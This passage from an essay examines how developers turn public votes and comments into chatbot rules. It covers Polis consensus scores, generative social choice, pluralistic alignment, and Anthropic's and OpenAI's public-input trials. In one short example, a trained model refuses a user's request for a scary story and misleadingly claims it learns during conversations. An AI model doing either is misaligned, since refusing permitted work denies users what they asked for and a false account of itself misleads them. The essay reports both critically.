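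These figures favour Nash learning, but they describe the worst possible population, and RLHF might lose little or nothing with a real one. RLHF's exponential loss also requires the compared responses to be very different from those the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know how much RLHF can lose when the compared responses come from that model, which would be a natural way to collect them. The guarantee covers average benefit, so it can hold even if a minority gets nothing.

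Nash learning doesn't fully solve the problem of near-copies either. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### Tests on trained reward models

These theorems cover one prompt at a time, and most of them assume that the developer knows exactly how people would vote on every pair of responses. Real data are much sparser. Procaccia and colleagues observe that developers often generate two new responses for each comparison, so a given response may appear only once. A reward model then has to estimate that response's Borda score from similar responses, and the theorem doesn't show how accurate the estimate will be.

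Procaccia and colleagues tested whether near-copies can change a trained reward model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. They built two sets of comparisons, one with extra near-copies, and trained a neural network on each. With the standard fit, adding the near-copies shifted the highest average reward from descriptions about romance to those about art. With the weighted fit, the average rewards for all three topics stayed roughly the same.

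This supports the theory under conditions that are realistic in one respect, which is that each response appeared in only one comparison. But the researchers simulated the annotators, used a single prompt, and added the near-copies themselves. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so neatly by topic.

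*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm to address the unanimity failure in reward models that use a weighted sum of features. On both synthetic and real preference data, its rankings contradicted unanimous and majority preferences less often than those of a standard Bradley-Terry model with the same kind of reward. The algorithm can handle incomplete rankings and cycles, but making it efficient for large numbers of responses remains an open problem.

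Both experiments examined reward models, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a chatbot may not inherit the good properties of the reward model used to train it. A developer could test this by asking a few hundred people to rank the same responses to contested prompts, training one chatbot with each method, and having a new group compare the chatbots. If the chatbots behaved almost identically, the choice of formula would matter much less than the choice of people and questions.

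## When no single answer suits everyone

Whichever formula a developer uses, some people will want incompatible things from a chatbot. The developer can avoid choosing one side by looking for statements that opposing groups all accept, publishing a small set of positions that covers most people's views, or letting the chatbot behave differently for different users.

### Finding what opposing groups share

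Polis, an open-source platform for online consultations, is the best-known tool for finding common ground. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used it, and so has Anthropic, to consult the public on a model's rules. It works like this:

1. The organiser writes some short statements. Participants see them one at a time, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add statements of their own.
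2. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into opinion groups.
4. It gives each statement a score for group-aware consensus, which is high only if every group supports the statement.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes such a statement as one that people probably approve of both inside and outside any given group. To calculate the score, the software works out the following fraction for each group and multiplies the results:

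(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 stop a few votes from looking like certainty. If only one person has voted, and they agreed, the fraction is 0.67 instead of 1.

Suppose a city asks 100 residents about using a chatbot to answer enquiries, and Polis divides them into groups of 80 and 20:

| Statement | Agree, of the 80 | Agree, of the 20 | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the phone line with a chatbot | 72 | 4 | 76% | 0.20 |
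| Add a chatbot but keep the phone line | 52 | 13 | 65% | 0.41 |
| Send staff to people who can't get online | 8 | 20 | 28% | 0.10 |
| Treat every resident fairly | 78 | 19 | 97% | 0.88 |

The first score is 73/82 × 5/22, or 0.20. Keeping the phone line scores twice as high, although 11 fewer people agree with it, because most people in each group support it.

The 20 therefore have a near-veto over what counts as consensus, but the score doesn't help them get what they want. All of them want home visits, yet that statement scores even lower than scrapping the phone line, which most of them oppose. If the city owes them access to its services, it should treat home visits as a matter of rights rather than wait for the other 80 to agree.

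The highest-scoring statement gives the city no guidance, so the criticism that this method rewards blandness is fair. Organisers can reject statements that are too vague to act on, although that gives them more power over the result. The score is most useful for comparing specific proposals, as in the first two rows.

### How the software draws the groups

A minority gets its veto only if the software recognises it as a group. If the software splits the 20 into groups of 12 and 8, the 13 who want to keep the phone line could be all of the 12 and one of the 8. That statement's score would then fall from 0.41 to 0.12, although nobody has changed their vote. A rival proposal supported by 48 of the 80, 6 of the 12 and 4 of the 8 would lose by 0.30 to 0.41 with two groups but win by 0.15 to 0.12 with three.

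Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the groups Polis identifies depend heavily on the software's design. Polis always looks for two to five groups, and three-quarters of the conversations ended with two. Each update starts from the previous groups, so the result can depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, he got the same number of groups in 70 of the 112 conversations he could test, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He doesn't claim that his groups are better. But a minority's veto shouldn't depend on who voted first, and organisers could at least check whether their main findings hold under a different grouping.

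The upper limit on the number of opinion groups may matter too. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) mentions a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which Polis found five groups. The standard software can report at most five, so there may have been more.

Polis also shows some statements more often than others. According to Gelauff, its formula favours new statements, statements that separate the groups, and statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. The formula uses the same kind of fraction as before, 11/12 against 1/12, and squares the ratio. A proposal that its first few readers disagree with may therefore rarely be shown again.

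Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 82 per cent drew more agreement than disagreement. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the formula, because participants may write agreeable statements anyway. A bug switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using that period to find out.

### Publishing a small set of positions

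Common ground leaves out whatever the groups disagree about, which may be what the developer most needs to know. The alternative is to publish a slate, a short list of statements that may conflict but together represent most people. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

As in the earlier vote on ten principles, picking the most popular statements can shut out a minority. And if the developer can pick only from statements that participants wrote, it may miss a better one that nobody thought of. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, address both problems. Their method uses a language model to write new statements and to predict how each person would rate them. While the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse, this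 method looks for several. For 100 people and a slate of five, it works like this:

1. Everyone describes their views in their own words and rates a few example statements.
2. The language model looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
3. The statement joins the slate, and the method assigns it to the 20 people whose predicted ratings for it are highest.
4. The method sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with the other 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

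Fish and colleagues prove that, if the language model performs perfectly, the slate meets a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement must represent an equal share of the people, and no group of 20 or more may all be assigned statements they rate below, say, 5 out of 6 when there is another statement they would all rate 5 or higher. If 60 people share one view and two groups of 20 hold two others, the 60 can claim three statements and each smaller group one.

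The guarantee requires only that one member of the group get a good statement, so the other 19 may get worse ones. A group of 19 has no guarantee, and a community that makes up 5 per cent of the population is covered only if the slate has at least 20 statements. Whoever sets the length of the slate therefore decides how large a minority must be to qualify.

Language models also do parts of the job badly. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 many people's views at once, it tended to write "milquetoast" statements, probably because it wrote them to suit everybody. They got better results by using a separate procedure to group people with similar views, then asking the model to write for each group. In a study of opinions on abortion, GPT-4o predicted people's ratings fairly well, with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-level scale.

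### Trials of the slate

In November 2023, as part of an OpenAI grant programme, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans what rules should apply when chatbots adapt to their users. The resulting slate had five statements, which gave these rules the highest priority:

- user control over how far a chatbot adapts and what data it gets
- a choice about whether the chatbot remembers personal data
- privacy and data security
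- no false or misleading information
- privacy, with consent before a company collects data

They then asked a new sample of 100 people to rate the statements, and assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that maximized the total rating. Seventy-five said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

These figures are excellent, but the subject made them easier to achieve. Four of the statements are about privacy or user control, which 72 of the original participants had brought up themselves. The first survey also included an example statement about letting users opt out, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing anyone's views. That statement captured the opinion of 49 of the 100 participants "perfectly". Five statements should do better than one, so only part of the 75 is due to the method.

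An August 2024 trial tested the method on abortion, a harder subject. Eighty-four of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, the top two levels on the scale. This suggests that the method can also represent people who disagree strongly.

Slates can mislead readers about how common each view is. In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give the example of nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side makes the split look even. Their version limits the total number of words and divides them in proportion, so the nine get nine-tenths of the text. The balanced summaries that Stray and colleagues tested would give each side half.

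Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and one Polis consultation, and its average satisfaction scores were 10 to 40 per cent higher than those of simpler methods. However, these scores were GPT-4o's estimates, and no reviewer or resident rated the slates. GPT-4o made the estimates using a different procedure from the one that had helped to write the slates. The two procedures' estimates correlated only weakly, which Boehmer and colleagues present as a sign of independence. Since both were supposed to predict the same people's preferences, the weak correlation also suggests that at least one of them predicts poorly.

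Even a perfect slate doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. A developer could follow all five statements on personalisation because they are compatible, but a slate on basic income might include one statement that the chatbot should argue for the policy and another that it should stay neutral.

### Letting behaviour vary

A developer can avoid choosing between such instructions by letting the chatbot's answers vary, or by putting several views into one answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways to do this. Suppose 45 per cent of a population support a basic income, 35 per cent oppose it and 20 per cent are undecided:

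| Form of pluralism | What a user who asks about basic income gets |
|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that covers every reasonable view |
| Steerable | An answer from whichever perspective the user specifies |
| Distributional | A single view, which is supportive 45% of the time, opposed 35% and undecided 20% |

The Overton form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what falls inside the window. Someone has to decide, and a view most people find outrageous may later turn out to be right. This form also used to require several models working together, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

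*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steering a model as adapting it to explicit attributes of the user, which isn't the same as following a request. For example, someone who mentions being Catholic hasn't asked for a Catholic answer and may want to know what atheists think.

A model can also appear to adopt a perspective without reasoning from it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models make decisions the way an organisation wants. It found that in one field, models were about equally accurate even though they followed the organisation's reasoning to very different degrees. A bank's model might approve the right loans without following the bank's reasoning, and the bank would find out only when the model misjudged an unusual applicant.

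The distributional form is the least suitable for advice. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that it isn't clear which population the answers should reflect, and that existing opinions may themselves be the product of inequality. A simpler problem is that each user gets only one view and may take it for the chatbot's considered judgment. Only someone who read thousands of answers would see the full range of opinion. On a factual question, this form would deliberately give some users the wrong answer. It makes more sense for stories and pictures, where variety is useful in itself.

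### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF, a variant of preference training, trains a separate reward model for each group of raters, then trains one chatbot to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. The chatbot still treats everyone the same, but the smallest group can now determine how. For example, with groups of 80 and 20:

| Answer | Reward for the 80 | Reward for the 20 | Average | Lowest |
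|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training on the average would favour X, but MaxMin-RLHF favours Y. It applies the worst-off rule to groups and has the same weakness.

The method also compares rewards across groups, but in the Bradley-Terry model only the gaps between rewards within a group are meaningful. If we add 1 to every reward in the smaller group's model, its predictions stay the same, but the lowest reward is now 0.9 for X and 0.6 for Y, so X wins. The developer must therefore put the models on a common scale, which means deciding how bad one group's disappointment is compared with another's.

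### Calibrated ensembles

Sorting raters into groups assumes that the developer knows which groups matter. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no groups. The method is to train a small collection of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each model a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the share of the total weight held by models that prefer the first answer equals the share of people who prefer it.

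Suppose people prefer one answer to another by 70 to 30. A single reward model has to rank one answer higher, which amounts to predicting a vote of 100 to 0. The error is 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. An ensemble of five equally weighted models can split four to one, which reduces the squared error to 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the average squared error the developer will accept, regardless of how many people there are. In their experiments, ensembles had a lower error than the best possible single reward model, and the models in each ensemble differed from one another.

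That result shows that the ensembles reproduced the votes more faithfully, not that users were better off. An ensemble can reproduce the votes without representing the people who cast them. In the earlier population of four equal groups, one for each combination of detail or brevity with warmth or bluntness, every vote splits 50–50. An ensemble of two models, one for detail and warmth and the other for brevity and bluntness, would match all those votes perfectly, but half the people would have no model that fits them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that votes without names attached can't reveal the true mix of preferences.

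They also show that a developer can remove models with extreme views and keep the ensemble nearly calibrated. This is reassuring if an extreme model rates cruel answers highly, but the method defines "extreme" as disagreeing with most people, which also describes a minority. Suppose 90 people and 10 people disagree about every pair of answers. The model for the 10 disagrees with a randomly chosen person 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the other model, so it could count as extreme. Removing it adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, but the ensemble no longer represents the 10 people. Someone should check which answers a model rates highly before removing it.

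### A model for each person

Personalisation goes further and gives each user their own reward model. Few people will supply enough data to train one from scratch, so developers can instead learn a few components that all users share, then estimate each person's weights on them from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues describe this method in their survey.

Suppose there are two components, detail and warmth. Ann's weights are 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and Bob's are the reverse. A long, dry answer scores 5 for detail and 1 for warmth, which gives a weighted total of 4.2 for Ann and 1.8 for Bob. A short, friendly answer scores 1 for detail and 5 for warmth, so its totals are 1.8 for Ann and 4.2 for Bob. A single model that averaged their weights would give both answers a 3, while personal models would score the long answer higher for Ann and the short one higher for Bob.

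There is plenty of room for this kind of improvement, since even the most popular model in PRISM's American sample was usually not people's favourite. But a few choices are weak evidence of what someone prefers, because many people contradict their own earlier ratings. And if Ann cares most about something outside the shared components, such as whether an answer respects her religion, her weights won't reflect it.

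### What personalisation does to users and to other people

Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and increase polarisation. They see this as a reason to keep ensembles small, so that no model is tailored to one person. But the number of models matters less than how they differ. An ensemble of two models, one for each side of politics, could give every user a chatbot that agrees with them.

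Defenders of personalisation can reply that adults are free to buy a newspaper that shares their politics. That is a good defence of a setting people choose for themselves, since readers of a partisan newspaper know what they are buying, but it applies poorly to a chatbot that infers someone's politics from a few clicks. Giving people balanced answers instead may also reduce their satisfaction only slightly, since people in Stray and colleagues' study approved of balanced answers nearly as much as of answers on their own side.

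Personalising a model for one user can harm other people who had no say in it. If Ann wants shorter answers, nobody else is affected. But if a landlord prefers a chatbot that writes threatening letters, a model that has learned this preference perfectly will help the landlord and harm the tenants, whose objections will never appear in the landlord's data. This problem gets worse as personalisation improves. Training on many people's judgments at least gives tenants a chance to be among the raters.

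### Who sets the limits

Personalisation therefore needs limits that apply to every user, because users who could adjust their own limits would not be bound by them. People who disagree about what chatbots should say must still agree on how much a chatbot's answers may vary between users. Developers currently decide this by including rules that users can't override in the documents that describe how their chatbots should behave.

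The earlier procedure for sorting questions suggests a fairer division. Rights come first, so no setting should let a chatbot deceive or threaten someone on a user's behalf. Users can control tone, length and memory. The public has the strongest claim to decide about political slant. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 would let chatbots adapt only their style, 45 would also let them take a political side when the user asks, and 25 would let them infer the user's side and take it without being asked. These options run from less adaptation to more, so the median is a reasonable choice. Here, it would let chatbots take a political side only when the user asks.

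Whoever runs such a vote should include people who don't use chatbots and ask directly about effects on other people. Fish and colleagues' trial shows why. In the first survey, 35 of the 100 participants worried that a chatbot's information could lead to direct harm, either because it was false or because it helped someone commit a crime or do something else harmful. The slate covers false information, but none of its five statements mentions what a user might do to somebody else.

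## Turning public input into a model's rules

Before a developer can train a model on public votes and comments, someone has to turn them into rules, and may change their meaning along the way. Two trials have left enough records to trace this process from participants' input to the model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. In 2025, OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

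### Collecting rules from the public

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the first trial. Participants used a version of Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. Staff from the two organisations made decisions at every stage:

| Stage | What participants did | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 adults took part | To ask only Americans, and only those who already followed AI |
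| Proposals | Submitted 1,127 statements | Which 21 statements to show as examples |
| Voting | Cast 38,252 votes | That people must vote 30 times before proposing anything |
| Moderation | Nothing | Which statements to remove, leaving 275 |
| Selection | Nothing | How much support a statement needed |
| Drafting | Nothing | Which statements to merge, and the wording of 75 principles |
| Training | Nothing | Which prompts to use, and how much weight to give harmlessness |

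Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post from October 2023, lists most of these decisions and admits doubts about several of them.

The sample resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily in race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. To get in, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four. The organisers added this screen because many people in their pilots had submitted confused or meaningless statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than both reading and talking about it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans. (Huang and colleagues also give an average of 34 votes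 per person. Their totals work out at 38 per person and 34 per statement, so they may have confused the two.)

The examples, called seed statements, showed participants what a usable rule looked like. Seven of the 21 came from the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written for Claude. At least nine of the 21 ended up in the public constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One public principle, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", matches one of Anthropic's word for word. This overlap suggests that the seeds made a material difference, although Huang and colleagues consider that unlikely because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

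Participants voted for these statements, so the support for them is real. But the seeds guaranteed some overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's. Anthropic's example of a shared principle, one on human rights, had started as a seed.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements without Anthropic, using criteria the two organisations had agreed in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with anything that training couldn't achieve. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. That reason made sense in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could report a crime, so the statement would now raise a real question about how the AI should behave. The organisers published the data from before and after moderation, so outsiders can check what they removed.

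### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The staff ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated support in each opinion group. Polis found two groups. The staff set the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85 per cent support in both groups. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 75 per cent in the other would score 0.71 and just miss. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements met the cut-off.

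Anthropic's staff based the cut-off on the length of the company's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too, so a longer constitution would have given the public more rules. They matched the lengths because the training method might have failed on a constitution of a very different length, and because it made the two models easier to compare. Those are reasonable aims for an experiment, but they have nothing to do with how much agreement a rule should need.

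The staff left out two conflicting seed statements because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution still includes vaguer versions of both ideas. It instructs the model to encourage "the common good between humans" and to respect "human autonomy", but doesn't cover what to do when these conflict.

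Next, three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they reduced ten statements about objectivity to four principles. Anthropic explains that participants saw only some of the statements, so several people might have proposed the same rule without knowing it was already there. Keeping the duplicates could have given such ideas too much influence in training. But the repetition may also have shown what people cared about most, and Anthropic isn't sure that merging was the right choice. It left the repetition in its own constitution, which uses the word "harmless" six times.

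Merging can also produce a rule with less support than its parts. Suppose 85 per cent of each group supports one statement and 85 per cent supports another. If no one opposes both, only 70 per cent of each group supports both, and the merged rule would score 0.49. Participants never voted on the merged rules, so nobody knows whether this happened.

Finally, the staff rewrote each statement as an instruction for choosing between two responses. For example, they changed "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" to an instruction to choose the response "least likely" to provide information without that confidence. This replaced a prohibition with a comparison, which a model can apply even if both responses are guesses.

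### Training and comparing the models

Anthropic trained two small models the same way, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. For each prompt, a grader model picked which of two responses better fit a principle, and the model being trained learned from those choices. All principles had equal weight, so a principle about creativity counted as much as one about not threatening humanity.

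Early versions of both models apologised for harmful behaviour when someone typed "hey", so the staff reduced the weight of the harmlessness data. The staff also trained both models on the same prompts. Anthropic now calls this a probable mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. For example, a principle about disability can hardly affect a choice between two answers about burglary.

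The finished models were hard to tell apart on most tests:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn head-to-head results into points. A lead of 22 means that raters would prefer the second model about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. (One table in the paper labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but the text discusses harmlessness.)

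The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that can't be answered from the information provided to check whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the large improvement on disability, but it doesn't obviously explain the other eight improvements. The public model may have been more likely to decline questions without a clear answer, which would help on this test. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. The comparison involved only one final model of each kind, so it can't show how much the scores would vary if Anthropic repeated the training with the same text.

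Both models' answers to political survey questions were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives', and the choice of constitution made no measurable difference to that slant. But the public model's answers resembled every political group's a little less, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. If they are right, the lower resemblance doesn't mean the constitution failed, because participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and an impartial chatbot will not answer surveys as they do.

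Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 public principles alongside Anthropic's 58. The two constitutions overlap in roughly half of their concepts, by the staff's count. The public's principles emphasize objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's do, and more often describe what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

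Some of the models' answers show what can go wrong between a vote and a behaviour:

- *A scary story.* When the staff asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other model wrote one. Huang and colleagues link this to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". People who voted for a chatbot that isn't scary may have been thinking of a sinister machine rather than a ghost story that a user had asked for.
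- *Learning.* Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter as it saw more data. This fits a principle about learning from mistakes, but it is misleading, because a chatbot's training doesn't continue while it talks to a user. The public constitution also demands truthfulness, and nobody had told the model which principle should win.
- *Confidence.* The staff asked both models whether they agreed with the principle about unreliable information. The public model agreed that accuracy mattered, then objected that withholding information because of low confidence "could limit transparency". Huang and colleagues count this as agreement, although the second half argues against the principle. The principle itself had begun as a seed that the staff wrote.

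Huang and colleagues chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the prompts don't show how often such answers occur. They also acknowledge having no direct test of whether a model follows its constitution. They suggest showing future participants examples of behaviour. Doing so in this study might have exposed the problem with scary stories before training began.

### What happened to the public constitution

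The Collective Intelligence Project called the trial a success in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* and hoped developers would build such processes into their main models. But the documented effect on Claude is small. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution as a result of this research. The rest of the public constitution remained experimental.

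In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Its opening credits list several Claude models among the contributors and thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers, but they don't mention a public vote or a sample of the public. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that two of the 15 named external reviewers were Catholic clergy. Expert reviewers can catch mistakes and raise neglected concerns, but they don't represent a population the way even a flawed sample of 1,002 people does.

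Anthropic describes the new constitution as the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. It says publishing the text lets people see which behaviours are intended and give useful feedback. This helps people contest a rule, but gives them less influence than participants had in 2023, when their votes decided which statements passed. The legal publication Lawfare says the document's significance will depend partly on which outsiders may help to shape it.

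The new format also makes public influence harder to trace. Participants in the 2023 trial could look for their ideas in a numbered list of short principles. Willison puts the new document at more than 35,000 tokens (very roughly 26,000 words), so an idea might be spread over several passages or appear only as part of an argument.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's work on public input began in May 2023, when it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to set rules for AI. Fish and colleagues' first slate, on personalised chatbots, came out of that programme. In 2024 OpenAI described its plan to use the first Model Spec in training as a continuation of its collective alignment work. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of its February 2025 changes to the Spec.

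OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more systematic attempt. OpenAI showed people examples of model behaviour and inferred rules from their reactions, whereas the Anthropic trial had asked people for rules without showing them the behaviour.

Hitzig and colleagues later built the CoVal dataset from these participants' answers. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. About a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world's population. For each request, participants ranked four responses. OpenAI had generated three of them to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and the other came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time.

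OpenAI then gave the same responses to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and asked it to rank them according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. If agreement means putting a pair of responses in the same order, random rankings would score 50 per cent. Four responses make six pairs, so a person whose ranking swaps only the ranker's top two would agree with it on five of the six, or 83 per cent.

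An 80 per cent match is quite high for contested subjects, but it doesn't measure public support for the Model Spec, because participants never read the document. OpenAI also admits that the ranker had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It may therefore have matched people partly because of that earlier training. Running the ranker again with no Model Spec, or with some rules reversed, would help test this. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the Model Spec would explain little of it.

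Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Two ways to draft a change

A disagreement over rankings doesn't show which rule people want instead. Suppose 70 of 100 people rank a speech supporting a tax cut above a refusal to write one. They might want the chatbot to write any political speech, only speeches for a general audience, or only speeches about economic policy. All three rules fit the rankings, but the chatbot would respond differently to other requests under each.

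OpenAI tried two methods of choosing between such possibilities:

1. *Automated.* A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and in people's explanations, then proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker ranked the responses again under each proposed text, and OpenAI selected changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'.
2. *Researcher-led.* A researcher read through the responses and wrote proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether each participant's explanation supported the intention behind a proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it.

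OpenAI tested two versions of the automated method. One gave the model large batches of conversations, which helped it find broad patterns. The other gave it one conversation at a time, which let it examine subtler points. The two versions produced proposals that overlapped substantially.

The researcher-led method caught things that the automated one missed. In one conversation, for example, a researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But one researcher can't read a million people's explanations, and even a careful researcher may find the rule they hoped to find.

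The automated method has a different weakness, because it rewards any wording that makes this particular ranker agree with these particular people. If a new sentence raises agreement from 80 to 84 per cent, it may express what people meant, or it may just happen to move GPT-5 Thinking's rankings closer to theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that another model could interpret the Model Spec differently and so produce different results. Testing the proposals with a second model, on conversations that neither model had used, would help show which explanation is right.

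OpenAI also worries that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret. This is more than a matter of presentation. Someone who wants to challenge a rule needs a reason they can examine, and a rise in the ranker's score isn't much of a reason.

### Which changes got through

OpenAI considered only preferences that participants broadly shared. It separated clarifications, which made the text match principles it already held, from changes to the principles themselves. Its staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing safety policy, product plans and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. They were less willing to change rules that users and businesses can't override.

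OpenAI says that it adopted some changes, deferred others and set aside the rest because of principle or feasibility. The best-documented results are:

- *Political content for a broad audience: adopted.* OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary from a company that sells AI services, sets out the old and new wording.
- *Tailored political content: not adopted.* LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) includes this among the proposals that OpenAI turned down. OpenAI's concern was that the same permission could allow targeted political persuasion on a large scale.
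- *Erotica: not adopted for now.* OpenAI grouped this with tailored political content as changes that raised practical difficulties "at this stage", which sounds more like a deferral than a refusal. It also pointed out that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

The objection to tailored political content is good, because someone who sees a chatbot write one leaflet for one voter has little reason to think about ten million leaflets. But OpenAI chose to ask about single conversations, then discounted the answers for that reason. If no answers could have changed the rule, the study gave participants no influence over it. OpenAI could ask people directly about mass persuasion, after they have heard the arguments.

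It is also hard to tell what effect the adopted changes had. OpenAI promised to include them in the next release of the Model Spec. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a third-party catalogue entry, links to a version dated 27 October 2025, but the existence of that version doesn't confirm that it includes any particular change. In March 2026 OpenAI credited "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", along with feedback forms and public criticism, with helping to produce many changes, but this general credit doesn't link any sentence in the current text to the August participants. To show such a link, OpenAI would need to publish a change log listing each proposal, its final wording and the version that included it.

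Participants never voted on the final wording in this study either. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that it could only be sure by going back to ask them about the proposed change and its effects on the model. It could have done this fairly cheaply by showing 200 of the participants each draft rule, with two or three responses the rule would change, and asking whether this was what they wanted.

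### Tracing a rule back to the participants

When a developer says that the public helped to write a rule, an outsider can check the claim by working backwards:

1. *Find the exact text and date.* A blog post that promises a change isn't evidence that the rule is in force. Compare the versions from before and after.
2. *Find the participants' own words.* Huang and colleagues publish a table of the statements behind their merged principles, but it has an error. Next to the principle on accepting people of different races, ages and religions, it repeats two statements about asking users for clarification. Anyone tracing that principle has to go back to the raw data.
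3. *Check who wrote them first.* Participants may have endorsed a staff member's sentence rather than proposed it.
4. *Count the people who judged it.* Look for the number of votes, the support within each group and the reason for the cut-off.
5. *Compare the wording at each step.* Look for prohibitions that became preferences, separate ideas that became one rule, and a rule that covers far more situations than people saw.
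6. *Look at what is missing.* The developer should list the proposals it removed or refused, with its reasons, including any that contradict the published rule.
7. *Ask whether participants approved the final version.* Support for an earlier statement, or for one response over another, is only indirect evidence.
8. *Test the model.* Find out whether the developer used the rule to train a model that people can actually use, then try requests on which the old and new rules would give different answers.

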